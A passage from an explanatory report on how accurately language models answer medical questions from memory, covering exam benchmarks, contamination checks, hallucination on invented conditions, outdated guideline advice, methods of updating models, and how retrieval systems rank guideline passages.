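| GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus (2026) | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Human pass mark | 60% | 50% |
| Human experts | 87% | 90% |

Google based its first medical model, Med-PaLM, on Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM had set records on several multiple-choice medical tests, but human reviewers found important gaps in its written answers. Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 reached roughly expert level on MedQA in 2023, and a model with only 9 billion parameters has since scored higher than both. On MedMCQA, the best models still score 6 points below experts. MedMCQA is a purer test of recall than MedQA because each of its questions tests a single fact.

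The study tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions. Besides questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, these included 303 clinical cases from MedBullets, an exam-preparation site, and 500 questions from PubMedQA. The best model also beat the expert score on PubMedQA, with 81.6% against 78%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy from memory, because the task is to judge whether the abstract of a published study supports a conclusion. MedBullets has no expert score, but every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points lower on it than on MedQA.

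Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model scored 8.7 points higher on average, but the gap was 1.3 points on PubMedQA, 8.8 on MedQA, 10.8 on MedMCQA and 13.4 on MedBullets. Size mattered least on PubMedQA, where the text supplied the evidence, which fits Li's finding that larger models recall more obscure facts. All six larger models beat the expert score on MedQA, but only two of the smaller ones did. The choice of model still matters for a hospital that can run only a small one, since Qwen 3.5 9B and the older Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size but their MedQA scores differ by 24 points.

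Some of the remaining errors come from faults in the tests. Twelve of the models all missed the same 107 questions, and at least eight models chose the same "wrong" option on 94 of these. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing all the questions it flagged across the four sets raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. A MedQA score of 95% may therefore be close to the highest possible.

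Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. A majority vote of the twelve models was right on 88.0% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 88.3%. A patient who asks several chatbots the same question and trusts the majority answer probably gains little over asking the best one.

### Questions that models may have seen before

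MedQA and the other sets are public and copied on many websites, so developers may have trained their models on the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model could correctly answer "sarcoidosis" to an exam question it was trained on, yet fail to suggest sarcoidosis to a patient who describes the same illness in other words. Its exam score would then overstate what it can do for patients.

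Developers rarely publish their training data, so Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for indirect signs that models had seen the test questions. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the missing question, which the strongest models managed about a quarter of the time. When models answered the questions with the options provided, average accuracy was 88.4% on questions a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on those it couldn't. Without the options, these averages were 62.9% and 48.4%.

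This gap could come from contamination, or from some questions being easier both to answer and to reconstruct by guessing. Even if contamination explains the whole gap, it raises the overall score only slightly, because most of the questions couldn't be reconstructed. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.8% on all the questions in this comparison and 88.6% on those it couldn't reconstruct.

Two further checks found little sign that models had memorised the wording. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 120 successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. None reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. In the second, the researchers asked each model to complete 180 questions from their first halves, sometimes naming the collection they came from. Naming it made almost no difference, with nearly exact completions in 10 of 2,160 attempts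 when the prompt named the collection and 4 of 2,160 when it didn't.

A model might still have read an explanation of an exam question and remembered the answer but not the wording, and neither check would detect this. Questions written after a model's training are better evidence. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that test designers keep some questions private, release new ones on a dated schedule, and report scores separately for questions newer than the model's training data.

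### What an exam score leaves out

An exam question has an agreed answer and supplies the relevant findings, whereas a patient may not know which symptoms matter. Exam scores also count a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, describes a trial with 1,298 participants and ten scenarios that doctors helped to write, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the models to work through the same scenarios did much worse. The models are now old, but the difficulty of turning one's symptoms into a good question doesn't depend on the model's age.

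Choosing what to do is also harder for models than naming the disease. In the same trial, the models alone picked the right course of action, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital, in only 56.3% of cases. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* reports similar scores from a comparison of 31 tools in which 29 physicians judged clinical decisions. GPT-5's answers matched the experts' 58.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.9%. The top tool scored 62.3%, but it draws on a medical knowledge base, so its score isn't a closed-book result. Doctors often disagree about treatment, so 100% is an unrealistic target.

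### Answers in the model's own words

Tests of written answers come closer to what a patient sees but are much harder to score, as the *ClinIQLink* test shows. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the test's 4,978 questions, which are at the level of a general practitioner and come in seven formats. Paid medical students checked each question against a source passage. The researchers tested unmodified, publicly available models without retrieval. The table gives the results for the top-ranked model, Llama 3.3 70B.

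| Format | Task | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | Judge a statement | 0.82 | Share correct |
| Multiple choice | Pick one option | 0.80 | Share correct |
| List | Pick every correct option | 0.68 | F1 |
| Short answer | State a fact | 0.24 | Similarity to reference |
| Short inverse | Explain why an answer is wrong | 0.49 | Similarity to reference |
| Multi-hop | Answer in several steps | 0.31 | Similarity to reference |
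| Multi-hop inverse | Find the faulty step | 0.45 | Similarity to reference, less a penalty for the wrong step |

The list questions catch errors that the simpler formats miss, because F1 penalises both omissions and extra items. If four options are correct and a model picks three of them plus a wrong one, its F1 is 2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 1 + 1), or 0.75. Both kinds of error matter in a question such as "Which of this patient's medicines are unsafe in pregnancy?" Qwen3-32B scored 0.74 on multiple choice but only 0.37 on lists.

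The 0.24 for short answers is a measure of similarity to the reference answers, not the share that were right. The scoring program compares an answer with the reference at three levels (words, sentences and the whole text), takes a weighted average, and subtracts 0.25 because even unrelated sentences have some measured similarity. An answer with a similarity of 0.6 at every level therefore scores 0.35, whether it is a correct paraphrase or gives the wrong dose. Colelough and colleagues concluded that the automatic scores couldn't reliably separate the best written answers from mediocre ones, and asked human annotators to rank some of them. Their finding that models criticise an answer more easily than they produce one needs the same caution, because repeating words from the question can raise a criticism's similarity score. Llama 3.3 70B may also have had an advantage, since the researchers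 had used it to help generate the questions.

Grading answers by meaning gives a more useful figure. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models this way without giving them answer options. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 76.5% of MedQA questions right but only 52.1% of MedMCQA questions. The MedMCQA score probably understates recall. One of its questions asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar, which nobody could answer as intended without seeing the statements.

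HealthBench, from OpenAI, uses conversations instead of exam questions. According to Lu and colleagues, 262 physicians from 60 countries created and checked its 5,000 realistic exchanges. Graders score a model's reply against criteria specific to each conversation, so a reply can earn credit for asking about a symptom the user hasn't mentioned as well as for stating a fact. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the medical statements were false.

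Hallucination rates that developers publish for their own models apply to closed-book answering only if search was off during the test. Readers also need to know whether a rate is the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one false claim.

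Lu and colleagues built a test of medical hallucination by adding traps to HealthBench conversations and published case reports. In one conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, the assistant blames stress and suggests resting at home, and the user then asks how best to rest. A good reply has to correct the earlier advice and tell the user to get emergency care. The model has the conversation or report in its context, but must use its own medical knowledge to notice the problem.

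Six models from 2025 failed between 29.1% and 59.0% of the criteria overall. On the conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, failing 16.5%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, failing 79.3%. Some criteria require the model to mention something, such as the patient's kidney function, and a reply that omits it fails, so these percentages don't measure how many answers contained invented information. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models tested, also judged the replies.

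### Questions about things that don't exist

Suppose a parent asks a model how to treat "Tarrow's fever", an illness made up for this example. Researchers call this a false-premise question. The model may describe a treatment anyway, because medical writing usually follows a question about treating a named illness with a description of the treatment, and seldom says that an illness doesn't exist. The model also has little basis for distinguishing an invented illness from a real one that appeared only once or twice in its training data.

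In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the cases. The researchers gave six models a shorter and a longer version of each case, with the same medical content, and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. The abstract doesn't mention any search tool or medical reference that the models could have used to check the detail.

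Omar and colleagues found hallucinations in 50% to 82% of cases containing an invented detail, depending on the model and the instructions. A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness in word choice made no significant difference, which would be expected if the invented detail made a false continuation the most probable one. Short cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

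The cautionary prompt helps a lot for a single added instruction, but a complete test should also include real but obscure conditions. A model that treated every unfamiliar disease name as suspect would never accept an invented disease, but it would also question real rare diseases and so fail the patients who have them.

A larger follow-up tested 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation. Some of the prompts were real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. A claim's wording mattered more than its correctness, and models tended to accept false claims in confident clinical language (HLTH, 2026). A false statement copied from a hospital letter may therefore mislead a model more easily than the same statement in a patient's own words.

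In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave 100 orthodontic questions to five models, of which Claude Opus 4.5 was the newest. They ran the test in May and June 2026, with search and all other tools off. Forty-five of the questions named something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up brand of brace or treatment protocol. They sorted the errors by what a clinician who believed them might do.

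| Type of problem | Share of the 500 answers |
|---|---|
| Any hallucination, counting every unverified reference | 89.8% |
| Any hallucination, counting only references that a search failed to find | 74.2% |
| Could change a treatment decision | 13.0% |
| Could waste money or time, such as an invented product | 19.6% |
| Makes checking harder, such as an untraceable reference | 84.0% |

An answer can have more than one type of problem. The 89.8% figure mostly reflects problems with references, so a reader who took it as the rate of dangerous advice would overestimate the danger about sevenfold. The 13.0% rate of serious errors is also hard to generalize to ordinary use, because nearly half of the questions contained an invented detail and the coding rules largely confined treatment errors to those questions. If all 65 serious errors came from the 225 answers to those questions, the rate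 of serious errors among those answers was 29%.

Models with overall rates from 73% to 100% had treatment error rates of only 10% to 16%. The serious errors also tended to occur on the same questions across models. The scoring partly explains this, since only some types of invention could count as a treatment error. Allaf and Ozcan chose their own severity levels, which nobody has validated yet. Their results can't be compared directly with those of Omar and colleagues, but they show that false premises still misled models released after GPT-4o.

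### The headlines about consumer chatbots

In 2026, news outlets reported that a fifth of chatbots' health answers were "highly problematic" and about a quarter were inaccurate, but both figures were for much older chatbots.

For an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*). They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and about 20% highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson towards harm or an ineffective treatment. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2.

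The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, which typically called for a list. Some questions, such as which supplements are best for overall health, can prompt a list of products though a better answer might question the need for any. The chatbots refused to answer only twice in 250 attempts, further evidence that the models of that time seldom abstained.

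The other figure comes from a competition at Pennsylvania State University in autumn 2024. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues collected 212 chatbot answers to real or imagined health questions from 34 participants for *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025). Physicians rated each answer from 0 to 5, and 76.2% of the answers received a validity rating of 3 ("average") or more, which the researchers counted as accurate. Penn State publicised the result in 2026 in *Calling Doctor GPT*.

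| Chatbot | Answers | Rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 73.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 84.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 50.0% |

The average mostly reflects Gemini 1.5 Pro, which supplied two thirds of the answers. Only one physician rated each answer, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. The organisers offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, which gave participants a reason to look for bad answers, but they also offered prizes for good ones. About a third of all answers received a harm rating of 3 or more, which is more worrying than the result in the headlines.

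Neither audit reliably isolates closed-book accuracy, because some answers may have involved a search. The *BMJ Open* researchers say that chatbots don't consult current information by default, but this general statement doesn't show whether a particular answer involved a search. Mingole and colleagues later compared their chatbots with versions that retrieved medical texts, which suggests they considered the original answers closed-book. However, participants used public chatbots, and confirming that the answers were closed-book would require a log of each search. The audits are better evidence of the answers people could get from chatbots in 2024 and early 2025.

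Results from smaller audits vary widely. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 21.6% to 43.2% of four chatbots' answers to patients were problematic, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026), four newer chatbots each answered 11 questions about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four inaccurate or misleading answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. No answer was potentially harmful. Perplexity is a search product, so its result isn't evidence about memory. Eleven answers without an error also can't establish that a chatbot is reliable, because one that was wrong 24% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 11 right.

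### What a small error rate means at scale

Suppose people ask a model a million medical questions and it answers 95% of them correctly. The number of wrong answers is:

1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000

Most of these wrong answers, such as a wrong date for the discovery of a drug, might do no harm. If 2% of the wrong answers would seriously harm someone who followed them, there would be 1,000 such answers. If half of the people who received them followed them, 500 would come to serious harm. The table uses the same assumptions for lower error rates.

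| Error rate | Wrong answers per million | Dangerous if followed | People seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |

The 2% and the one half are only illustrations. No study described here measures either figure for the questions people ordinarily ask, and neither can be worked out from exam scores.

Average accuracy also doesn't show who gets the wrong answers. Suppose 900,000 of the million questions are about common conditions, with an error rate of 2%, and 100,000 are about rare ones, with an error rate of 32%. The model makes 18,000 errors on common conditions and 32,000 on rare ones, again 50,000 in total. Its average accuracy is 95%, but someone asking about a rare condition gets a wrong answer almost a third of the time.

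Ordinary tests are too small to find rare, dangerous errors. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, a test of 3,076 questions has about a 74% chance of finding none (0.9999³⁰⁷⁶). In a million questions, the same model would give about 100 dangerous answers. Testers would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can find such errors sooner by concentrating on risky subjects, such as children's doses, but the resulting error rate no longer reflects the rate in ordinary use.

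Whether 500 injuries would be too many depends partly on what those people would have done without the chatbot. Experts, who score 87% on MedQA, would get 130,000 of a million exam questions wrong, while the best model would get about 53,000 wrong. In practice, though, a doctor can examine the patient, order a test or look something up. Without the chatbot, people with no access to a doctor might have relied on a relative's advice or done nothing, and some of them would have come to harm.

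A model can also repeat the same error to many more people than a doctor can. A doctor who misremembers a dose puts her own patients at risk, and different doctors misremember different doses. If 2,000 of the million questions concern one drug and the model has stored the wrong dose for it, most of those 2,000 people will get the same wrong answer, and asking again is unlikely to correct it.

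## Answers that have gone out of date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so its parameters can't hold advice that appeared later. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, two weeks after the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its starting age for routine mammograms. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, about six months before the new recommendation.

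A later cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because a model can give old advice even when the newer advice was in its training text.

### Why old advice persists

Pre-training works the same way on every document, whatever its date. A leaflet from 2017 and one from 2025 may both begin a sentence with "The Task Force recommends", and the model learns to continue with 50 from the first and with 40 from the second. Training doesn't label either number as current, and a web page rarely carries a notice that its advice has lapsed.

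Suppose websites publish 1,000 pages a year that give the Task Force's starting age, all correct when published. The age was 50 for more than fourteen years, from November 2009 to April 2024. A model with a cutoff in spring 2025 would have been trained on about 14,000 pages giving the age as 50 and 1,000 giving it as 40, so about 7% of the pages would be current. The number of pages giving 40 wouldn't equal the number giving 50 until 2038. In practice the imbalance is probably smaller, because changes in advice get extra news coverage, many later pages mention both ages and identify the newer one, and developers can give recent text more weight.

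### What an outdated mammography answer looks like

In 2016 the Task Force again recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 50 to 74. For women aged 40 to 49 it recommended an individual decision. It gave this recommendation a C grade and the one for the older group a B, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *USPSTF lowers recommended screening age for breast cancer to 40 years*. USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2024) replaced both with a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74.

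A model trained mostly on older text would probably write something like "The Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74, and women in their forties should discuss screening with their doctor." This was correct until April 30, 2024. The answer has no hedging because the pages the model learned from were correct when they were written, and the current answer would sound just as confident.

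Checking the advice online might not expose the error either, because the American College of Physicians still gives almost the same advice. A woman who finds the College's page could conclude that the chatbot is up to date, even though it has attributed the College's advice to the Task Force.

According to estimates that the USPSTF commissioned, starting breast cancer screening at 40 instead of 50 prevents 1.3 more deaths from the disease per 1,000 women screened over a lifetime, and 1.8 more per 1,000 Black women.

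### Reviews that changed their conclusions

Vladika and colleagues looked for outdated knowledge in language models using reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the trials on a medical question and often updates its reviews as new trials appear. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini turn each one into a question with an answer of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 question-answer pairs. Two annotators checked 100 pairs and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the answers correct.

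There was more than one review for 1,535 questions, and the answer had changed for 512 of them, or a third. The annotators checked all 512, which form a second set called MedChangeQA. Most often, the answer changed because new trials had settled an open question. In 2011, for example, reviewers couldn't say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little.

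Eight models answered from the question alone. On MedChangeQA, six of them matched the old answers better than the new ones, but by less than 5 points of F1 (averaged over the three possible answers). Llama 3.3 matched the new answers better, by 7.4 points. Depending on the model, 32.0% to 40.6% of responses gave the outdated answer. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models had memorised outdated knowledge. The figures are weak evidence for this, because a model picking one of the three answers at random would also give the outdated one about a third of the time.

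The scores by year are more persuasive. On the full set, the average F1 of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before 2016. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that began several years earlier. Newer reviews may also ask harder questions, which would account for some of the decline.

Some models cited the outdated evidence by name. Asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral 24B answered yes and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. That review did support probiotics, but the 2023 review that replaced it called for more trials. The date gives readers something to check, but GPT-4o almost never included such a clue. It used the word "studies" in 13,493 of its 16,501 answers and "Cochrane" in two.

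To find out where old answers come from, Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training text for the title of every review. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often, which fits the idea that old advice persists through repetition. However, they only counted titles and didn't trace any answer to a specific document. OLMo 2 was also one of the two models that matched the new answers better than the old ones, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

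### Knowing a recommendation but not its date

Clinical guidelines give a clearer test because each version is dated by year. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions, called TempoMed-Bench. Each question names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, an earlier one, two that appear in neither version, and "I don't know".

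Without search, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the earlier one 15.1% and one of the two invented ones 2.9%. The earlier recommendation therefore made up 84% of its wrong choices, compared with the third expected if it had picked among the three wrong options at random. The invented options may have been easy to rule out, but this result is still much better evidence than MedChangeQA that models store superseded advice and sometimes give it.

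Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because other writers have had less time to cite them. This would also explain why answers usually matched the current version of a guideline rather than an older one. The "current" guidelines in the test date from as early as 2008, so many of them have had years to be cited.

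The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the earlier recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget old guidelines during training. Another possibility is that models store both versions without linking either firmly to a date, and so give whichever is more probable.

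A smaller experiment fits the second explanation better. For guidelines with exactly two versions, the researchers asked GPT-5, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether the old recommendation was in force and whether the new one was. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its answers followed no consistent pattern. However, one stray answer among the 54 in a case was enough to break a pattern, and judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 55 cases.

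Old recommendations still matter for judging past care. If a doctor in 2019 didn't order a mammogram for a healthy woman of 44 after talking it over with her, the doctor was following the Task Force's advice at the time. A model that applied the 2024 advice to her records would wrongly flag this as a lapse.

Search repaired only part of the problem. Guan and colleagues gave two models access to ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can look up medical literature.

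| Model | Search tool | Right on current guidelines | Right on earlier guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5's score without search is 9 points higher here than in the main results, so the rows are best compared only with each other. The best combination still got nearly half the questions about earlier guidelines wrong, and two of the four combinations did slightly worse on current guidelines than the model alone. In one failure, the model found the right guideline, but a web search then added other documents that conflicted with it.

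### Updating a recommendation with the new guideline at hand

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave models the new evidence directly instead of having them search for it. Their test, ChronoEvo, builds on the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues assembled. GPT-5 compared successive versions, extracted each recommendation that had changed, and checked it again in a separate step. This left 1,709 revisions from 308 pairs of guidelines. They fall into 12 types, including new recommendations (541), changed doses or schedules (152) and outright replacements (73).

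The design has three conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model receives only the clinical topic and has to state the current recommendation. In the prior-only condition, it also receives the earlier recommendation and its year, which might bias it towards the old advice. In the full-evidence condition, it receives the earlier recommendation and passages from the new guideline, and has to use the passages to update the recommendation.

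The paper's main text gives scores only for the full-evidence condition, so ChronoEvo doesn't yet show how often models give outdated advice from memory or how much the new evidence improves their answers.

GPT-5 judged whether each response reflected the direction of the change (recognition), agreed with the new guideline (clinical correctness), and included every clinically important part of the change (full incorporation). For example, a model that read the 2024 mammography advice and wrote "Screening should now start at 40" would pass on recognition but might fail on full incorporation for leaving out the two-year interval or the restriction to women at average risk. The table shows six of the fourteen models.

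| Model (with the new evidence supplied) | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it still scored 20.1 points higher at recognising revisions than at fully incorporating them. Larger models scored higher on most measures, but this gap was only 1.5 points smaller for the largest Qwen3 model than for the smallest, a difference that could be due to chance.

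Most of the incomplete answers did not repeat outdated advice. Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but it wrongly kept old advice in only 5.9% of its responses. That rate was 10.6% when a guideline extended a recommendation to more people, as the mammography revision did, and 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new. Many of the other failures were omissions. The instructions may have encouraged these, since they asked for a concise answer and longer recommendations were harder to incorporate in full.

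Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of conflicting older advice. This cut the share of responses with old advice from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of responses that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

Because GPT-5 helped to build the test and also graded it, two surgeons judged 300 of the responses without seeing its grades. They were slightly stricter than GPT-5, and found that 92.3% of the responses recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. Of the 144 responses that didn't fully incorporate it, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were acceptable but incomplete. The sample included extra cases of some types of revision, so these shares don't apply to the whole set. Clinical correctness is probably the more useful measure for a patient, and GPT-5.6 Sol was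 clinically wrong about one time in twelve when given the new guideline.

### Changing what a model has stored

Supplying current documents is the usual remedy for outdated knowledge, but developers can also try to update the model's parameters. The most thorough way is to continue pre-training on recent text or to train a new model. Both move the cutoff forward but take a lot of computation, and old pages still influence the model unless the developer removes them or gives them less weight. Vladika and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.3 did best on questions whose answers had changed because its training gave extra weight to recent text, but Meta hasn't published enough about its training data to confirm this.

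Updated answers can also go out of date. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) reports that the Task Force met in November 2026 with eight new members, its first meeting to take up recommendations since March 2025. If the Task Force changes its mammography advice again, a model retrained to give 40 as the starting age will need another correction.

Fine-tuning takes less compute and can target the facts that a model gets wrong. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, showed Qwen3-4B current recommendations from American cancer guidelines and asked whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend instead and how the two differed. They had another model write training questions about these contrasts. The "old" recommendation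 in each contrast came from Qwen3-4B's own answer, so it may never have appeared in a guideline.

In the best of their four question formats, the model has to match several patients to answers from one shared list. For mammography, the patients might be a woman of 44 at average risk, a woman of 78, and a woman of 44 with a BRCA1 mutation. The list would include "every two years", "not enough evidence to recommend for or against" and "this recommendation doesn't apply". Each answer is right for one patient and wrong for the others, so the model has to learn the conditions along with the new rule.

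Direct editing is meant to change single facts. AlphaEdit, for example, calculates a small change to the parameters that makes the new answer more probable while disturbing other facts as little as possible. RECIPE, which researchers also class as editing, leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a short learned prompt when a question concerns an edited fact. But editing a fact may not update other answers that depend on it. A woman who followed the 2016 advice from 50 to 74 would have 13 mammograms, and one who follows the current advice from 40 would have 18. A model edited to say "40" could still answer 13 when asked for the total.

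Huang and colleagues compared the methods by having the model determine the stage of 1,992 real cancer cases under current rules. They also used HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, to check whether an update had damaged the model's other abilities. Only the retrieval method in the last row supplied documents during the test.

| Update to Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasons | HealthBench Professional score |
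|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, shared answer list | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |

Fine-tuning with the shared list helped most and did not measurably worsen the conversations, although the updated model still got more than a third of the stages wrong. A second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved about as much. Both editing methods lowered the model's score on the conversations by at least 60%. RECIPE raised the number of correct stages almost as much as fine-tuning, but the model gave correct reasons for its answer slightly less often than before.

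These results come from one specialty and small models. Huang and colleagues work for the health company of iFlytek, a Chinese technology firm, and they propose the shared-list format themselves, so replication by others would be valuable. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% of the stages right without any update, which suggests that a stronger model can be a better choice than an updated weak one.

A hospital that checks an updated model against outdated questions could easily conclude that a successful update had failed. Huang and colleagues also used MedGUIDE, an older set of questions based on cancer guidelines. For liver cancer, 92.2% of its answers still matched current guidelines, and the best fine-tuning raised the model's score from 63.1% to 82.1%. For the most common type of lung cancer, only 43.8% of the answers still matched, and the same fine-tuning lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.2%,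 even though the model's accuracy in staging that cancer under current rules rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

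## What retrieval adds to medical answers

In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Llama 3.2 11B, how much contrast liquid a three-year-old weighing 15 kg should receive for a CT scan. It answered 5 to 10 mL from memory, and 22.5 to 30 mL (1.5 to 2 mL per kilogram) when given passages on contrast media. Researchers testing other models sometimes found that adding documents raised scores by only a point or two, or lowered them. The effect depends largely on whether the library contains the answer and whether the model could already give it without retrieval.

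### From the question to a cited answer

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system on a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer and published its settings in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. Suppose a hospital runs the same system on its guideline for contrast media, and a doctor asks, "How much contrast for a child of 15 kg?"

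Before the doctor asks anything, a program splits the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Neighbouring passages share 64 tokens, so a short sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Splitting can still separate a table of doses from the heading showing that it applies to children.

When the question arrives, the system runs two searches. One is a keyword search with a formula called BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question:

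score = Σ w × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × L/A))

The sum runs over the words in the question. For each word, w is a weight, larger for rarer words, and f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. L is the length of the passage, and A is the average passage length. The constants k and b set how much repetition and length count. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) used k = 0.9 and b = 0.4 in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. With these values, in a passage of average length, one mention of a word adds its full weight to the score, two mentions add 1.31 times the weight, and ten add only 1.74 times. A passage that contains "contrast", "child" and "kg" once each therefore usually scores higher than one that just repeats "contrast".

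Keyword search can miss the right passage if the guideline says "paediatric patients" where the doctor wrote "child". Embedding search gets around this by comparing meanings. A separate embedding model turns every passage into a vector (a long list of numbers) and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system converts the question the same way and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it in direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

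The system now has two ranked lists to combine. Vollmer and colleagues did this with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points for coming r-th on a list and adds up the points. Suppose the passage on children's doses comes third on both lists, and a passage on adult doses comes first in the keyword search and eighth in the vector search:

Children's doses: 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317

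Adult doses: 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311

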